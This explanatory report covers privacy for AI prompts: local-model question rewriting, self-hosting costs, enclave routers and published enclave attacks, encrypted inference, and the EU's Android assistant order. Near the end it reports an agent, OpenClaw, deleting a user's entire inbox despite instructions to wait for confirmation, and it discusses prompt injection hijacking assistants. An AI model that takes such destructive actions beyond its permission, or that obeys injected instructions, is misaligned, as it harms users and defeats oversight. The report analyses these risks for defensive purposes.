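An organisation can have a small model on its own machines write a new request instead of cleaning the original. In PAPILLON, the local model reads the user's message and writes a question that leaves out the private details. The remote model answers the question, and the local model combines that answer with the original message.

In the best combination, 85.5% of the final answers were good enough, compared with 88.2% when GPT-4o-mini received the full message. The questions revealed 7.5% of the private details. The local model scored 81.5% without any help, which is better than GPT-4o-mini did with redacted messages. For these everyday requests, using the remote model therefore added four percentage points but revealed some private details. Sometimes the rewritten question didn't ask for what the user wanted. In one case the user wanted an email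 rewritten, and the local model asked about cheap ways to travel.

The choice of local model greatly affects how many private details are revealed. In the 2026 follow-up, Li and colleagues adjusted the instructions of six local models to improve their answers and make users harder to identify. Afterwards, the models revealed between 11% and 67% of private details. One Qwen model revealed almost twice the share it had before, probably because the adjustment did not directly penalise revealing such details.

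*Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea to programming. A local agent running on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, reads the code, edits it and runs the tests. It can ask a remote model up to three questions per task. The remote model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main experiment, receives only those questions.

Before training, the agent tended to quote the names of functions and files. The researchers had it repair faults in practice projects, made it ask for advice at regular intervals and kept the questions from successful repairs. Another model then rewrote each question to describe private items by their role. For example, a question might mention "a token-generator callable" instead of the function's name. (This rewriting model sees the original questions, so a company would have to run it in-house.)

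The researchers kept a rewritten question only if it passed two main checks. First, it had to contain fewer private names than the original, no passwords and at most two suspicious names. For the second check, they returned the project to its state at the moment of the question, gave the agent the remote model's answer to the rewritten version and let it continue. The repair still had to pass its tests. They then fine-tuned the agent on 300 such questions, together with steps from its own successful repairs.

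The test used 500 real faults from public projects, with three runs each. The last column counts five-token sequences copied from the code.

| Setup | Faults repaired | Runs with a question | Private names per question | Copied sequences per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 25.3% | None | None | None |
| Untrained, free to ask | 24.6% | 4.8% | 4.42 | 8.4 |
| Untrained, told to protect privacy | 23.8% | 1.4% | 4.64 | 9.5 |
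| Untrained, with placeholders | 25.0% | 4.6% | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Trained, free to ask | 37.6% | 7.4% | 1.20 | 5.9 |
| Trained, working alone | 36.2% | None | None | None |

Training cut the number of private names per question by nearly three quarters. Placeholders hid slightly more names, and a company could use both methods together. Telling the agent to protect privacy made it ask less often, but the questions it did ask revealed as much as before. Jiang and colleagues call this "privacy by silence", so a low total of leaked names does not prove that the questions are safe.

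Most of the improvement in repairs came from training the agent, not from DeepSeek's advice. The trained agent repaired 36.2% of the faults without advice, and DeepSeek's answers added only 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A company could keep nearly all of the benefit without sending any data out.

A stronger adviser may help more. With Claude Opus 4.8, the trained agent repaired 40.6% of the faults, though its questions contained 2.31 private names on average. On 89 separate command-line tasks, it solved 39 with Claude's help and 22 alone. But it asked for help in only 10 of those tasks, so at least 7 of the 17 extra successes must come from variation between runs.

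Checking that a rewritten question still led to a successful repair was essential. Without this check, the agent revealed fewer names but repaired only 22.4% of the faults with Claude's help, compared with 40.6% with it. The agent had probably learned to leave out details that the adviser needed.

The method greatly reduces what a provider receives. The untrained agent's questions averaged 487 characters, or roughly 120 tokens, so even three of them total only about 360 tokens, compared with 120,000 in the fifty-turn example. However, the company has to rely on a small model for the actual work. The study does not measure how many more faults the remote model would have repaired with direct access to the code, but the number is probably large. The figures also cover only text copied word for word, not what a provider could infer from a question.

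### When the task is the secret

Wang and colleagues give the example of a health authority that has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals during an outbreak. Its local model removes the hospitals' names and all the numbers from the question before sending it to a remote model. The question still reveals that a health authority is running short of supplies, which the authority may want to keep secret.

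Removing names and numbers in this way barely affected how well the remote model could guess what the user was doing. In a test of 100 tasks, its first guess was right 93% to 99% of the time after redaction and 94% to 99% of the time with the full request.

Their own system, PriCon, has the local model turn the task into a different problem with the same mathematical structure, then translate the solution back. The hospitals become computing jobs that compete for processors, or the whole problem becomes a search for the cheapest route through a network. When both the setting and the type of calculation were disguised, the remote model's first guess at the original problem was never right, but this used about seven times as many tokens as simple redaction. Every method solved all the tasks, so the test was too easy to show whether the disguise makes answers worse.

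The disguise works only if the local model can separate the problem's structure from its subject. A question about the effects of a particular drug has to name the drug, and a model cannot review a draft merger agreement without reading it.

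## Running the model where outsiders cannot read the data

If a model has to read a draft merger agreement in full, the organisation can still choose where the model runs. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines, run a model inside a sealed part of someone else's processor, or encrypt the text so that the provider computes an answer without decrypting it.

### Running an open-weight model in-house

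The machine's graphics processors need enough memory to hold all the model's parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a good gaming card. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it takes up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. Seven processors with 96 gigabytes each could hold it, but the one gigabyte left over is too little to run it, so in practice a company needs at least eight.

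With eight processors, the machine has 97 gigabytes left for users' conversations. Chang and colleagues measured up to 11 gigabytes of intermediate numbers for a single coding session on a large DeepSeek model, so the machine could hold about eight sessions of that size at once.

Staff can cost more than hardware. Suppose the machine costs $120,000 and lasts four years, electricity and space cost $1,000 a month, and an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends half their time keeping it running. The total is about $11,800 a month, and the engineer accounts for 70% of it.

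Vartziotis and colleagues traced ten weeks of one engineer's use of Claude Code. That use would cost about $224 a month if a provider charged $0.30 per million tokens read from its cache, $3.75 per million written to it and $15 per million produced. At those rates, the company's own machine would pay for itself with about 53 such users, and halving the machine's price would lower that number only to 47. These prices are illustrative, so a company should replace them with current quotes. It may also need a second machine if more than eight people run long sessions at the same time.

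The most capable models are closed, so a self-hosted model will usually also perform somewhat worse. How much worse depends on the task. The small local agent that Jiang and colleagues trained repaired 36.2% of faults alone and 40.6% with advice from Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude would probably have done much better with direct access to the code. Before buying anything, a company can measure the difference by renting the open-weight model it would host from a provider and testing it against the closed model on tasks that contain no confidential data.

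A badly secured model server can expose prompts even if the company keeps them on its own hardware. If anyone on the internet can use the server without a password, strangers can run their own work on it at the company's expense and try to exploit known flaws in its software. If they can also open its logs, they can read the prompts, as visitors to DeepSeek's unprotected database could have done. Wiz found similar mistakes on hundreds of LiteLLM routers.

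A company that hosts its own model no longer has to trust a provider, but it still has to trust its own administrators, the makers of the server software and the model's developer, since the model's parameters may contain a backdoor.

### How a client checks an enclave

Many organisations rent machines, and whoever operates a rented machine can normally read its memory. An *enclave* is part of a processor designed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks all other software from using it, including the operating system and the *hypervisor*, the program that divides a cloud machine among customers.

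Isolation alone doesn't tell a distant customer which program is running, or whether there is an enclave at all. The customer's client finds out through *attestation*:

1. The processor loads the program into the enclave and computes its *measurement*, a checksum of the exact program.
2. The client sends the enclave a random number.
3. The enclave returns a signed document with the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the certificate for its encrypted connection. The signature traces back to the maker of the platform.
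4. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The random number shows that the document is new, and the fingerprint ties it to this connection.
5. If everything matches, the client sends the text.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. An enclave program that forwarded every prompt to its author would pass all five steps if the client expected that program's measurement. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that compiling it produces the measurement the client expects.

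The customer also has to trust the chip's maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, lists what this involves: AMD must not have put a backdoor in the chip, it must keep its signing keys safe, and the firmware of its security processor must not have exploitable flaws. The customer must also trust whoever houses the machine not to physically attack the hardware.

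### AEGIS, a router that cannot read its traffic

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies this to routers. In AEGIS, only the part that handles readable text runs in an enclave. That part decrypts the client's request, forwards it to the provider and returns the answer, changing neither. The operator's ordinary software still checks customers' accounts, chooses which provider account to use and counts tokens for billing, but it never receives the text. It can choose a provider only by name from a list built into the enclave program, so it cannot redirect a prompt to an address outside that list.

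The customer runs a small program beside the client that performs the attestation check and sends nothing until it succeeds. With some earlier enclave routers, the client can verify an answer only after sending the prompt, which is too late if the prompt contains a password.

The part of AEGIS that handles readable text is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to review. The researchers used a broader count to compare AEGIS, at 1,236 lines, with the nearest open-source alternative, at 10,434. They also planted ten flaws in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. One of the two flaws Codex missed let the operator's software influence which model the request named.

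The researchers tested four attacks in which a dishonest router operator rewrites a tool call, replaces a software package with a malicious one of a similar name, makes such changes only under certain conditions, or searches the traffic for passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them. This is stronger protection than the client-side checks that Liu and colleagues tested, because it gives the operator no readable text to change or copy and does not depend on recognising a suspicious command. The tests cannot rule out a flaw that the researchers did not think of.

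For small requests, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for 2. The delay rises with request size, reaching 52 milliseconds for one megabyte. The last request of the earlier fifty-turn example would be roughly half a megabyte and be delayed by about 30 milliseconds, which is small compared with the second or more a model takes to answer.

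AEGIS does not protect against a malicious provider, which still receives the whole prompt and can alter the answer. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter, itself a router, so a customer who used it through AEGIS would be protected from the first router but not from OpenRouter.

The operator can also still see the length and timing of messages. It can exploit them more easily than a network eavesdropper, because it handles every connection and can send its own prompts to learn what patterns they produce. Padding built into the enclave program would hide the lengths, and the operator could not switch it off, but the prototype has no padding.

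AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so customers have to trust Amazon instead of the router's operator. Amazon designs the platform and runs the machines.

### Enclaves that hold the model

Keeping text from the provider as well requires running the model itself in a protected environment. Apple has done this since 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors with enclaves, as its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains.

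Apple adds other safeguards to the enclaves. It keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak data if tampered with, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also promises to publish all the programs so that outsiders can inspect them. Users still have to trust Apple, because its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The protections on Google's machines were due to arrive gradually during a summer preview.

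Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for Google's mobile devices. Google states that administrators cannot access the programs and that the machines check one another's attestation before exchanging data. Google designs the AI chips that run the model, writes the software and operates the data centres, so a user has fewer independent parties to rely on than with Apple's arrangement.

Google paid the security firm NCC Group for an outside review, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it (NCC Group, 2025). They examined the overall design, the encrypted connections and the hardened chip platform, but not the part of the system that uses AMD's enclaves. Researchers have since published several attacks on those enclaves.

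Other services let customers run their own models. Google Cloud publishes instructions for running an inference server in an enclave, so that clients can send encrypted prompts that only the server can decrypt. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google was previewing enclave machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 processors, as a cheaper alternative to those with the H100. DigiCert, a company that issues security certificates, provides attestation for them, so customers do not have to rely only on Google's own assurances. A company could run an open-weight model on such a machine without buying hardware, but it would still have to secure the server program and trust the chipmakers.

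### Attacks on enclaves

Since September 2025, researchers have broken the main enclave technologies of Intel and AMD repeatedly.

| Attack | Published | Access the attacker needs | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical access to install a device | Intel and AMD enclaves with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD enclaves with DDR5 memory, and Nvidia's attestation |
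| Key extraction from EPYC Milan | May 2026 | Software only | Attestation on AMD's first chips with SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | A brief visit and control of the machine's software | Intel and AMD enclaves with DDR5 memory |
| Mior | September 2026 | Software only, with control of the hypervisor | AMD enclaves |

The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker can compile a dictionary of these values and recognise them later. The device that records them sits between a memory module and its slot and cost under $1,000 to build. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

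Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to certify its attestations. With that key, they could sign false attestations for programs that ran outside any enclave. They also passed off one computer's Nvidia attestation as another's, and ran a language-model interface that appeared to be protected but was not.

Guards at a data centre would not fully solve this problem, because an attacker could extract a key from their own machine elsewhere and use it to pose as a legitimate enclave. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where the machine running the enclave is, or accepting only processors known to be in secure places. Apple's ledger of machines serves a similar purpose.

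DDRop uses a device built from $159 of parts to block writes to memory rather than read it. The device makes a memory module discard new data without notifying the processor, which then reads the old data. The old data still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used this on Intel machines to give a virtual machine with a backdoor the measurement of a legitimate one, so it passed attestation. In the default security mode, they could also switch a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode and copy its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 97%.

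Possible attackers include data-centre technicians, people who handle the hardware in transit, and authorities with the legal power to demand access. An enclave therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for a government to obtain prompts from a cloud company.

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel maintained that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the attack of the same name, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the encryption in existing processors. AMD made one exception in December 2025, when it released fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

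The makers' position is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to attack because an attacker has to install a device on the machine. The position offers little reassurance to a customer of an unknown reseller that keeps its servers in an office, because the most likely attacker is the operator, who has all the access needed.

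The software attacks are more troubling because physical security does not stop them. In the Mior attack, a malicious hypervisor misdirects data while the machine starts up, so the processor leaves important protections off. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the hypervisor can then read and change a customer's memory or forge an attestation, which AMD's enclaves should prevent. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret behind the attestation keys in AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Customers should therefore find out which processor a service uses before they rely on its attestation.

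An attacker may also divert the connection without tampering with the enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into this attack led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. In this attack, the client checks a genuine enclave but encrypts its data for a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among others. AEGIS also ties its attestation to the connection, so it would need the same test.

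Even with these flaws, an enclave prevents many ordinary leaks. An employee who opens the wrong log or an intruder with a stolen administrator password would normally find only encrypted text. They would have to attack the enclave itself to read the data.

### Computing on encrypted data

*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The client encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the client can decrypt the result. Language models also use operations such as division and exponentials, so the server replaces these with approximations built from additions and multiplications. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, which the server has to restore regularly in a slow step called *bootstrapping*.

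The customer does not have to trust the chipmaker or the provider to keep the text secret. But Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who published an open-source system for running Llama 3 on encrypted prompts, assume that the server carries out the calculation honestly. Their system prevents the server from reading the text, but not from running a different calculation and returning a wrong answer.

Speed is the main obstacle. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) reports that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. The fastest results for small Llama models are in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For both, the table gives the time to read 128 encrypted tokens, or about 100 words.

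| System | Model | Graphics processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues, September | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues, November | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues, November | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 25.3 seconds |

Progress has been fast. Park and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 295 seconds on eight H100 processors, almost twelve times as long as the November result. Their own 85-second run also processed 3,968 unencrypted tokens. This setup suits a prompt that is mostly public, with a few confidential details at the end.

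Writing an answer takes even longer. In the system of Park and colleagues, each output token took 33 seconds, so an answer of 500 tokens would take about four and a half hours. Encrypted inference is far too slow for a coding agent. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the length, eight H100s would need about six and a half hours to read the 120,000 tokens of the fifty-turn example. Part of the work grows with the square of the length, so the actual time would be longer. Encrypted inference might suit a short, very sensitive question that can wait, provided a small model can answer it.

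### Which models each approach allows

An organisation can host only models whose parameters it can obtain. This excludes Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's best models, whose developers decide where they run. The same limit applies to a rented enclave. Apple's and Google's private systems run models those companies chose for their own products, so a customer cannot connect a model of its own.

A developer could offer a closed model inside an enclave and let customers check the attestation. It could keep its safety filters by running them in the enclave too, as Google's system does. But human reviewers could read flagged conversations only if the program in the enclave released them, and Anthropic currently relies on such reviews for its most capable models.

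Encrypted computation would also let a developer keep nearly all of its model's parameters on its own servers. In Fan and colleagues' system, the client needs a lookup table from the model to convert each token into a list of numbers, which it then encrypts. The provider's filters could not read the prompts. The systems listed in the table all use Meta's open-weight Llama models.

AEGIS works with closed models because the provider receives an ordinary request and does not have to cooperate. Adding a provider changes the list inside the enclave program, which changes the program's measurement, so customers have to approve the new version before they can use it. Since the provider reads everything, a customer that wants a closed model still depends on the provider's contractual promises about what happens to the text.

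The host system can limit the choice further. Cursor's servers receive every request before the model does, and GitHub's servers do too if an administrator enters the key on GitHub. An organisation that wants to keep its text from everyone else needs a client that connects directly to the model's address.

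## The European order to open Android to rival assistants

A host system can also limit how much data a chosen model receives. The largest public dispute about such limits concerns Android, Google's operating system for phones. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. (It issued a separate order on search data the same day.)

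The order applies the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for very large platforms, called *gatekeepers*. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies' services the same access to its operating system's features as its own services have, and may not charge for it. A user who installs another company's assistant replaces both the client and the model, so that company decides what its app sends from the phone to its servers.

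### What an assistant could read and do

The order covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass a certification first.

| Feature | What the assistant can receive or do | Certification allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Appear over the current app and receive data about what the user is doing | No |
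| Always-on wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even when the display is off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use screen contents, location and other signals to make suggestions unasked | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
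| Screen automation | Operate other apps by imitating the user | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Models already on the phone | Use Google's Gemini Nano models | No |
| The assistant's own local models | Install and run them on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the order, counts 12 features, probably because it lists access to Google's own apps separately, while the Commission includes it in structured integration.

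In one of the Commission's examples, a user's partner sends a message asking about a flight, and the assistant finds the flight number in the user's email. To do this, the assistant has to read the message and search the email. If its model runs on a server, the provider receives at least part of both. Structured integration would also cover Gmail, Drive, Docs and Messages, so on a phone used for work the assistant could reach company documents.

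With screen automation, an assistant could order everything on a shopping list. It would open the list and the supermarket's app in a separate window, read both and press the buttons. It might also see the delivery address and earlier orders. Under structured integration, an app's developer chooses which tasks to offer. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent, so an assistant might be able to operate an app even if the developer hasn't offered it any tasks.

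Two of the features could reduce how much data leaves the phone, because an assistant could use a local model for simple tasks. But the order does not appear to require this. In its response to the Commission's consultation, Apple (2026) pointed out that the April draft explicitly allowed assistants to send users' data to the cloud.

### Google's conditions and the deadline

The Commission relies partly on existing EU data protection and cybersecurity law. Users also decide which assistants to install and which features each one may use. For the five features marked "yes", Google can set privacy and security conditions, but they must be objective and treat all companies alike. Google and independent certifiers check whether an assistant meets these conditions.

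Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks. The main deadline, 1 August, is 13 weeks after 1 May, so if assessments take the full four weeks, an assistant that fails its first would have time for at most two more.

Sources differ on that deadline. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) gives June 2027, while the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will get the first changes "as of July 2027". According to the Commission's more detailed page, Google must include the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The earlier dates may be guesses at when Android 18 will come out. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants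 listen for their own wake words at the same time.

The order is binding, but this procedure does not allow fines. The Commission would have to open a separate investigation to penalise Google for not complying.

### The case for equal access

The Commission argues that rivals cannot compete fairly with Gemini while only Gemini can use many of Android's most useful features. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. A better model is of limited use to them if it cannot read the screen or act in other apps, as Gemini can.

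Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, reply in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. This figure shows that an assistant can attract users without deep access. But most of what people ask a chatbot doesn't require access to other apps, so the figure is weak evidence about competition between assistants that book taxis or answer messages. Google also points out that phone makers can give deeper access to partners they have vetted. A rival would then need a deal with each manufacturer, and its users would lose the features if they switched to a brand without one.

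Smaller developers would benefit most from a general right of access. The Commission had consulted the Android developer of Home Assistant, an open-source smart-home program, who welcomes the order in the project's *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026). Neither Home Assistant, which would gain access to wake words and sensors, nor Google is a neutral party.

### Google's objections

On the day of the order, Google objected in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that outside apps would get powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now do. Kleidermacher and Liderman made three more specific complaints in August.

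They object that Google must give any app continuous, hidden access to the microphone, camera and screen. The list of features that Google may restrict does omit ambient data. That is hard to justify, since the list includes the Bluetooth setting and a live microphone is at least as sensitive. But "hidden" seems wrong, because the Commission says the conditions for user consent and awareness are the same as for Google's own services. If Android shows a recording sign when Gemini uses the microphone, it could presumably show one for a rival.

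They also write that, under the order, users must be able to bypass certification and give any app abilities such as screen automation. The Commission's explanation does not mention a bypass. If the order does require one, the objection is strong, because a fraudster on the phone could talk a victim through the bypass.

Kleidermacher and Liderman's third complaint is that outside certifiers could approve assistants without any oversight by Google. They want Google and phone makers to keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke. According to Wolters Kluwer's account of the 32 pages of measures, Google already has much of this power. It approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm.

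Wolters Kluwer has the opposite worry, that Google has too much control over its competitors. Google may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but there is no obvious standard for judging this. In a 2025 decision about Apple and connected devices, the Commission held that a gatekeeper could not exclude others merely because it did not trust them, since nobody can verify trust independently. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission probably changed its approach because it considers AI agents riskier than connected devices. The final order also requires Google to publish fewer of its progress reports than the draft did, so rivals will find it harder to show that Google is treating them unfairly.

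Twelve security specialists signed the post by Kleidermacher and Liderman. They support its call for more consultation with experts but do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. At least four of them work for testing and certification companies, which could earn money from the new programme. Another works for NCC Group, the firm Google paid to review its Private AI Compute. One signatory, David Rogers of the security company Copper Horse, had called the proposals in the Commission's April draft dangerous for "every citizen of this world". The Commission added certification after that draft.

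Privacy authorities have played a smaller part. Apple complained in May that the Commission had apparently not involved the European Data Protection Board or the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In its July press release, the Commission mentions working with privacy experts on anonymising search data, but not on Android. The Board warned about accidental recordings in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, which apply to Google's assistant as well as its rivals.

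### Which risks Gemini shares

Many of the dangers Google and Apple describe come from giving any AI model this much access, whoever made it. Others arise only when more companies get that access.

| Risk | Does Gemini share it? | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a message or web page take over the assistant | Yes | Limits on what it can do without confirmation |
| The assistant misunderstands a request | Yes | Confirmation before payments and deletions |
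| It mishears its wake word and records a conversation | Yes | A visible recording sign and few assistants listening |
| The company behind it stores or misuses the data | Yes, but the company is Google | The user's choice of company, and data protection law |
| A criminal's app poses as an assistant | No | Vetting |

Prompt injection is a weak argument for reserving access to Gemini. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition described earlier, which Apple cites. The newer Gemini 4 Argon withstood tailored attacks far better than three open-weight Chinese models did. So whether switching assistants raises this risk depends on the assistant. However, these tests covered models in simulated tasks, not finished phone assistants.

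Any agent can make mistakes. Apple cites OpenClaw, an agent that deleted the entire inbox of a director at Meta in February 2026 despite instructions to wait for confirmation. Because instructing the model was not enough, the operating system would have to block the deletion until the user agreed.

Each additional assistant that listens for a wake word can add accidental recordings. If each one mishears its phrase once a week, a phone with three assistants will make three accidental recordings a week and send them to up to three companies. Apple also mentions a 2017 Burger King television advertisement that deliberately set off viewers' Google Home speakers, which shows that outsiders can exploit Google's own wake word too.

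The clearest risk from opening access itself is a fake assistant. Apple describes how a malicious app could wait until the user calls it up in a banking app, then cover the screen with a false login page. Under the April draft, the app would also receive a screenshot, which would help it copy the bank's design. The long press on the home button is not one of the five restricted features, so certification might never examine such an app.

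This kind of fraud predates the order, though. According to Apple, the banking malware SharkBot has for years misused Android's accessibility functions to read other apps and start transfers. Criminals can already get dangerous permissions by deceiving users, and a new official route to those permissions could make the deception easier.

### Consent, vetting and limits

Consent works best for deciding which company should have the data. A user who trusts Anthropic more than Google can reasonably choose Claude. But the partner in the flight example never agreed to let either Claude or Gemini read the message. An employee might also consent on behalf of an employer without realising it. The employer may have negotiated zero data retention for its own systems, while the employee's assistant sends the same emails to another provider on consumer terms.

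Consent also offers little protection against fraud or hijacking. The victim of a fake assistant has agreed to its requests, and a hijacked assistant uses permissions the user gave it for good reasons. Ashwini Rao of the security firm Eydle, whom Kleidermacher and Liderman quote, says that people tire of approving every step of a long task.

Vetting can keep out obvious fakes, but a certificate covers only what the certifier examined. xAI could switch Grok Build's uploads on and off from its server without updating the program. A developer could change an assistant in the same way after certification, so certifiers would need to repeat their tests and monitor what the assistant sends.

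A fair way to check Google's conditions is to see whether Gemini would meet them. If Google required that no attack ever succeed, Gemini 4 Argon would fail too, at least without the additional defences that Google's researchers switched off for their test. Google could instead set a maximum success rate for attacks, publish the test and apply it to every assistant, including its own.

EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a compromise in April that would give all assistants ordinary app-level access but require certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep access. The final order takes a similar approach to the five restricted features. Extending certification to ambient data and the long press would answer Google's best objection, but small developers would have more tests to pass.

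Limiting what an assistant can see and do for each task would help even when vetting fails. An assistant that orders groceries needs the shopping list but not the user's messages, and the phone could ask the user to confirm before the assistant pays. The order forbids Google from adding unnecessary friction for rivals, but it would probably allow a confirmation step that also applies to Gemini.

### Apple's alternative

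Apple proposes that a trusted agent in the operating system handle the assistant's requests for the user's data. If the assistant needed a flight number, for example, the agent would check that the request matches what the user wanted, search the email and return only the number. The assistant's provider would never receive the rest of the inbox. This design resembles the one described earlier, in which local models send a remote model only a narrow question, not the private text.

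Such an agent could greatly reduce data disclosure, but the company that controls the operating system would decide what data every rival receives. Rivals would have equal access only if the company's own assistant had to go through the same agent. The agent would also be an AI system that reads untrusted emails, so an attacker could try to hijack it.

The order does not bind Apple, but Apple warned the Commission against applying the same measures to iPhones. iOS 27 reportedly contains private interfaces for replacing the model that Siri uses on servers, though Apple had not opened them to developers as of September 2026. If Apple opened them, Siri would presumably remain the client, and Apple would still decide what data the outside model receives. Requests would probably also leave Private Cloud Compute, Apple's protected servers. The Android order goes further because a rival's own app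 could collect the data.

### Google's appeal

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google Ireland challenged the Android decision in the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists the challenge as Case T-639/26 and reports that the companies want the decision annulled in full or in part. As of 2 December, its timeline showed no ruling. Google's senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said the order would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*.

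An appeal to the General Court does not automatically suspend a decision, so Google still has to publish its draft conditions by 1 February 2027 unless the court orders otherwise.

Google could also make access equal by taking features away from Gemini. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) raises the possibility that Google will reduce Gemini to an ordinary app in the EU, or severely restrict what it can do there. No assistant would then have the deep access that the Commission wants rivals to share. Models would be exposed to less of users' data, but users would have to open their apps and order their groceries themselves.
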